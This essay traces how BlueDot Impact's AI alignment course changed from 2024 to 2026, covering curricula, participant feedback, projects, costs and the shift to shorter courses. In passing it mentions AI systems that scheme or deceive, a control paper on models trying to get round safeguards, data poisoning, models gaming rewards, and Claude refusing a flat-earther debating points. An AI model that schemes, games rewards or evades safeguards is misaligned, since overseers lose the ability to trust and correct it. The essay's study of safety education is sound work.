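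One facilitator objected more fundamentally that the techniques taught on the course don't help people understand how to address the fundamental problems of alignment. Jones reports this without answering it. In a reading on topics the course left out, BlueDot Impact partly agrees, saying that most of the course dealt with experimental research on today's kind of AI, that future systems may work differently, and that the field has no agreed definition of alignment. It directs readers to agent foundations, the theoretical research that BlueDot had cut from the course after 2023, and to several other approaches. One is shard theory, which treats a trained system as a collection of influences that become active in different situations, rather than as something pursuing a single goal.

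Participants gave BlueDot little reason to bring the theory back. Some interviewees wanted less theory and more hands-on work, though one asked for a week on agent foundations. But beginners' preferences are weak evidence of whether the facilitator was right. An introductory course can make clear that researchers disagree about whether current techniques will be enough, even though it can't settle the question.

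Interpretability was the most popular topic and also drew the most complaints. Its readings had the highest ratings of any session, but several participants found them very hard, and more than one suggested spreading the material over two weeks. Jones listed making the session more accessible as a priority. He also accepted that BlueDot often underestimated how long technical readings would take, but pointed out that no single estimate could suit everyone.

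Some participants and a facilitator said that 20 hours was too little for a substantial project. As in March, several of BlueDot's suggested projects were too big for a beginner, and people often got stuck on programming problems and wanted more technical help. BlueDot's updated project guidance for October kept the same advice on hours and scope. But BlueDot did put the submission deadline on the main course page, because people had struggled to find it.

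## The October 2024 round and the shorter courses that replaced it

The October round had the same shape as June's, with eight weekly sessions and then four weeks on a project. BlueDot Impact left the last curriculum of the long course online without a date. It is very probably October's, because its readings for session 2 closely match those that a participant described that winter. The eight sessions were:

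1. AI and the years ahead
2. What is AI alignment?
3. Reinforcement learning from human (or AI) feedback
4. Scalable oversight
5. Robustness, unlearning and control
6. Mechanistic interpretability
7. Technical governance approaches
8. Contributing to AI safety

The session on robustness, unlearning and control, which BlueDot had added in June, therefore stayed in the course. Jones had considered dropping AI control from it because nothing later built on the topic, good readings were scarce and people could learn it fairly easily afterwards. He seems to have kept it, since the required readings in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* include a paper on staying safe with a model that is deliberately trying to get round its safeguards. The unit also requires two pieces on adversarial attacks and two on unlearning.

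### The new session 2

The main change was to session 2, which Jones had blamed for leaving the course's focus on catastrophic risks unclear. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* lists seven required readings, which take 2 hours 10 minutes and together make a case for worrying about AI. Papers on inner misalignment and on whether AI systems would seek power were optional.

A machine learning researcher covered most of the readings in a series of blog posts, *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2024). After Jones's introduction to the terms, a video by Robert Miles explains why goals are hard to specify and why a system pursuing one goal tends to adopt others. Jacob Steinhardt argues that larger models behave in ways nobody would predict from smaller ones, so researchers need thought experiments as well as measurements. Nate Soares argues that a system much smarter than people won't necessarily be good for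 them unless somebody designs it to be.

Two of the remaining readings describe how things might go wrong. Holden Karnofsky's describes companies fighting for market share while safety researchers warn them about the risks. Ajeya Cotra's compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has to choose adults to help run a company. The child can't tell which candidates really want to help (saints), which only want to please (sycophants) and which have plans of their own (schemers).

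The blogger had come to the course assuming that the big AI companies had these problems under control, and left the session much more worried. But the blogger struggled with the last two readings. Karnofsky's opening seemed overdramatic, though the race between companies was realistic enough to be depressing. The sycophants in Cotra's essay were believable, since recommendation algorithms already give people what they want to hear, but the schemers seemed unrealistic and too much like people. The blogger had an easier time accepting technical papers on the same problem, found independently, and suggested replacing Cotra's essay with something more sober. The blogger also asked a chatbot whether it was a schemer. It said it was safe, and when pressed it agreed that the blogger should be sceptical of it.

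The cohort also couldn't decide whether a simple failure was outer or inner misalignment, because there was a good case for both. The blogger concluded that noticing a failure mattered more than classifying it. That seems right to me, and Jones's own introduction includes a similar warning.

This is one person's account, and people who write weekly posts about a course are more enthusiastic than most participants. Still, it suggests that the new session could change the mind of someone with technical training, and that the stories put this reader off more than the underlying claims did.

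### Human feedback and whose principles to use

Most of the June participants whom BlueDot interviewed could recall the gist of the main techniques. The blogger's post on session 3, *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* (2025), describes all the main steps of training on human feedback and explains why developers stop the model from drifting too far from its original version. Otherwise, it can learn to produce gibberish that happens to score well. The blogger had studied reinforcement learning and presumably had the readings to hand, so writing the post was much easier than recalling the method weeks later in an interview.

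The post also explains how Constitutional AI works, in two stages:

1. The model answers harmful prompts, criticises its own answers against a written set of principles and rewrites them. Developers then train it on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
2. The retrained model produces pairs of answers and judges which of each pair fits the principles better. Developers train a reward model on those judgements, along with human ratings of helpfulness, and use it to train the model further.

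The cohort discussed a paper that found some leading models leaned left politically, possibly because of their training data and the people who rated their answers. The blogger then tried a small experiment with Claude, Anthropic's model. Claude gave advice on debating people who think the Earth is flat, but refused when the blogger claimed to be a flat-earther and asked for debating points. By the end of the week, the blogger thought choosing a model's principles was considerably harder than training it to follow them, and wondered who would get to choose.

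Participants also had less free time than the timetable assumed. The blogger's post on the first session, *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course*, reports that the reading took much longer than the estimated two to three hours a week, mainly because it required extra background. Someone without a PhD in the area would probably have needed even longer.

### What the course left out

BlueDot gave participants a reading on research that the course didn't cover. Agent foundations and shard theory were both on the list. BlueDot Impact also names:

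- Developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's internal structure changes during training, where mechanistic interpretability looks at the structure itself.
- Cooperative AI safety, on what happens when many AI systems interact. Each might be safe alone and still cause trouble together.
- Model organisms of misalignment, where researchers deliberately build a deceptive model in a controlled setting to learn how deception arises.
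- Technical moral philosophy, on how to work out which goals an advanced system should have. This includes collecting the public's views on a model's principles.
- Imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning. The first trains a system to copy people, and the second tries to infer people's goals from what they do.

BlueDot Impact had given June participants a nearly identical list, so the October revisions didn't change the course's scope. It explained only that eight weeks can't cover everything. That is fair, but model organisms seem the oddest omission. Research on them involves the kind of experiments on today's models that the course favoured, and it bears directly on the claim the blogger found hardest to believe, that schemers are realistic.

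### Projects, and the missing results

BlueDot Impact kept the project phase much the same. In *October 2024 AI Alignment project prize categories*, Jones (2024) announced £200 prizes for the best technical research and the best governance project, and £100 prizes for the best outreach project and the best interactive one. Each category also had a £50 runner-up prize. The prizes totalled £800, down from £1,150 in March.

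BlueDot does not appear to have published a review of the October round, or any figures for attendance, reading ratings or project grades, so it is unclear whether participants rated the new session 2 more highly or better understood the course's purpose. BlueDot had also advertised on Facebook and Instagram for the first time, but in late October Jones had not yet analysed the results and doubted that they would be reliable. There may have been no review because Jones later left to work on safety at Anthropic, and because BlueDot had started to replace the course before the round ended.

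### The hackathon

In June 2024, BlueDot Impact told donors that it would try turning the project phase into a weekend hackathon that summer. It wanted to see whether a short, intense event would keep people more engaged and lead more of them to do useful work later.

There is no sign that this happened on the alignment course, though BlueDot Impact may have tried a hackathon on another course without writing about it. The June and October rounds both had an ordinary project phase with weekly meetings. In September, BlueDot still described a hackathon as something it could run in future if it separated projects from the courses.

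BlueDot later got involved in hackathons. Its *DEF/ACC Hackathon*, a one-day event in San Francisco on 22 November 2025, was about technology for defending against advanced threats. According to the event page, 156 people went. Prince and Josh, two interns at a company that helps people found start-ups, ran another hackathon with BlueDot on AI security. In October 2026, BlueDot published an account of a weekend hackathon on AI tools for better decisions. These were separate events, so they can't show whether a weekend would have worked better than four weeks of project meetings.

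### The proposal to split the course

In September 2024, BlueDot Impact proposed breaking its alignment and governance courses into modules. It gave several reasons, most of them about people it was losing.

Some people never started the course. Applicants could wait up to three months for the next round, which was shorter than the earlier wait of a year but still long enough to lose interest. Others who had run BlueDot's courses had found that fewer people signed up for one long course than for two shorter ones. The application form also put people off, and only about half of those who reached it from a LinkedIn advert completed it. BlueDot also thought it could judge borderline applicants better after seeing how they handled the first few sessions.

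Others started and didn't finish. The longer a course runs, the more likely a new job or an emergency is to interrupt it. Anyone who dropped out halfway and wanted to return had to wait for another round and repeat a lot of material.

The remaining problem was repetition. BlueDot estimated that the alignment and governance courses shared almost two-thirds of their content, and some people who took both complained. The estimate counts the project phase as shared. In BlueDot's breakdown, the four introductory weeks and five project weeks make up 9 of the 13 weeks, or 69%. But BlueDot acknowledged that someone could do an entirely different project the second time. Without the projects, the overlap is four weeks out of eight. Staff were also rewriting much the same introduction for each course, and the proposal began when someone designing a course on AI regulation noticed they were doing it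 again.

BlueDot proposed three parts. The first was a self-paced introduction of five sessions on how AI works, who is building it and why, its risks, its benefits and what AI safety involves. Anyone could start at any time, and participants would pass or fail on automatically graded assignments. The second was a shorter core course on alignment or governance, and the third was a separate project course. People already working in AI safety could then skip the project, which had put a couple of them off applying.

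BlueDot's biggest concern about projects was that fewer people would go on to do one. Submissions had increased and improved when it previously made the project phase more compulsory, though it had changed so much else that it couldn't be sure of the cause. It called the hoped-for benefits for projects "highly speculative". It also worried that an open course would make its certificates less valuable, since people could cheat on assignments marked by a language model or another student. Another concern was that its staff and software might not cope with ten times as many students.

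I think the proposal underrated the risk that people wouldn't finish a self-paced course open to anyone. Few people finish open online courses, and this format would also lose the cohort, which participants had repeatedly said kept them going. BlueDot did raise the possibility of adding discussions, but mainly considered how much work they would be.

### Five-day courses

The first course to come out of this kept the discussions. *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* announced a free online course for 2–6 December 2024, with three hours a day of reading and small-group discussion. ("Transformative AI" means AI that changes society on a very large scale.) BlueDot Impact's *Intro to Transformative AI* offered 20 places, with applications considered as they arrived. BlueDot had proposed an introduction without applications or facilitators, but this course had both. It solved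 the problems of the long wait and the long commitment, but didn't increase the number of people BlueDot could teach at once.

The Fast-Track followed a week later, on 9–13 December. It also had 20 places and was for people who already had machine learning skills. In the announcement, Dewi Erwan called the format an experiment that BlueDot might not repeat.

BlueDot Impact ran its five-day *AI Alignment Fast-Track* more than once. The timetable has a slot in every week from 6 January to 28 February 2025, but BlueDot hasn't said how many of these ran or how many people took part. Applications closed on a Thursday, decisions came the next day and the course began the following Monday. Each day, participants spent two hours on an adapted version of the alignment curriculum and an hour and a half in a discussion with around five others. BlueDot expected them to have taken the introductory course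 or to know the equivalent. There was no project. To earn the certificate, participants had to attend all five discussions and complete the readings and exercises.

BlueDot gave the total as about 15 hours, but five days at 3.5 hours each is 17.5. It said people could do this alongside full-time work, though that would make for a hard week for most of them. The final round began on 24 February. BlueDot published no attendance figures or participant ratings, so it is unclear whether it stopped running the course because the format had disappointed or because it wanted to build something else.

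BlueDot Impact put the cost of the short course at about £600 per participant and invited people to pay at the end what they thought it was worth. Its 2024 forecast had been £550 per student across all its courses, most of them far longer. The two figures may not cover the same expenses, but cutting the hours by about two-thirds evidently didn't cut the cost in proportion. Finding applicants, assessing them and arranging groups takes about as much work for a one-week course as for a twelve-week one, and the Fast-Track spread its costs over very few people.

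### The 2025 plan

In 2025, BlueDot Impact stopped running its AI courses under the name AI Safety Fundamentals. It moved everything to one website, mainly because maintaining several took too much technical work, and then planned a new set of courses.

BlueDot Impact says it made the change because the results of o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024, persuaded staff that AI progress had sped up and that their courses weren't comprehensive enough. Staff interviewed more than 50 experts, who disagreed about strategy. Those most worried about bad actors tended to want governments to control AI training, while those most worried about concentrated power preferred to spread the technology widely and make society more resilient.

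BlueDot settled on "defence in depth", the principle of using several independent safeguards so that one failure isn't a disaster. It divided the work into five layers: preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting dangerous abilities, constraining what models can do, withstanding attacks that get through, and adapting society to advanced AI. The old alignment course had mostly dealt with detection and constraint. BlueDot planned four main courses: AGI Strategy, AI Governance, Defensive Engineering, and the alignment course's successor, Technical AI Safety. A two-hour introduction called Future of AI came before them, and specialist courses would come after.

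The launch was due in late 2025. BlueDot doesn't seem to have published the exact start date of Technical AI Safety, but a graduate's summary, *Technical AI Safety*, dates the six-week course to 2025. The plan changed, and BlueDot's later list of courses includes biosecurity but not Defensive Engineering.

### Technical AI Safety and the project sprint

As of late 2026, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free 30-hour course that people can take in six days or six weeks. Each of the six units has two to three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour discussion with around eight others. BlueDot recommends taking AGI Strategy first and offers a two-hour self-paced course for anyone who doesn't know how language models are trained. The self-paced course is a much smaller version of the open introduction BlueDot proposed in 2024.

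The course still covers human feedback, scalable oversight, interpretability and control. It gives more attention to evaluations, and the graduate's summary also mentions filtering training data, data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the data) and models that deceive people. Governance no longer has its own session in BlueDot's outline, as the 2024 proposal had suggested. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* still includes Jones's introduction and Cotra's essay describing schemers. It also has a reading on recent leading models that found ways to earn rewards without doing the task properly, which now gives sceptical participants some evidence from real systems.

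The project is now a separate course. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* takes 25 hours (an earlier list gave 30), including a one-hour group check-in each week. BlueDot Impact gives priority to graduates of Technical AI Safety and expects most participants to be comfortable with coding, although others can write an essay. The suggested projects are more modest than in 2024, when the top grade required novelty. Participants extend an existing paper or improve research code, and past participants have reproduced findings by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This seems a sensible response to earlier complaints that the suggested projects were too large for a beginner. People with the best projects present them for two or three minutes at the *Technical AI Safety Demo Day* and then discuss them in small groups.

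The table compares the time each course requires, using BlueDot's own estimates.

| Course | Schedule | Learning | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, October 2024 | 8 weeks, then 4 weeks of project | 32–40 hours | About 20 hours |
| Intro to Transformative AI | 5 days at 3 hours | 15 hours | None |
| Fast-Track | 5 days at 3.5 hours | 17.5 hours | None |
| Technical AI Safety | 6 days or 6 weeks at 5 hours | 30 hours | Separate 25-hour sprint |

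Technical AI Safety followed by the sprint takes 55 hours, about the same as the 2024 course's 52 to 60. The new arrangement is shorter mainly because people can stop after Technical AI Safety and still have completed a course. The Fast-Track did cut discussion time, to 7.5 hours, compared with nearly 15 in the long course and 12 in Technical AI Safety.

Graduates' accounts are favourable but few. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer wrote that the course filled many gaps and that they changed what they were working on after the interpretability unit. BlueDot has not published figures like those it gave for March and June. Its headline numbers are hard to use because it doesn't explain how it arrived at them. In 2025, it counted about 1,000 graduates in "high-impact jobs" out of roughly 5,000 people trained across all its subjects. By late 2026, it had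 trained more than 10,000 people and wrote that hundreds were working on making AI go well. BlueDot seems to be counting different things, so the number probably hasn't fallen.

BlueDot also has not published the share of Technical AI Safety graduates who go on to the sprint. That figure is needed to check the main risk it identified in 2024. When the project was part of the course, half of the June participants submitted one.
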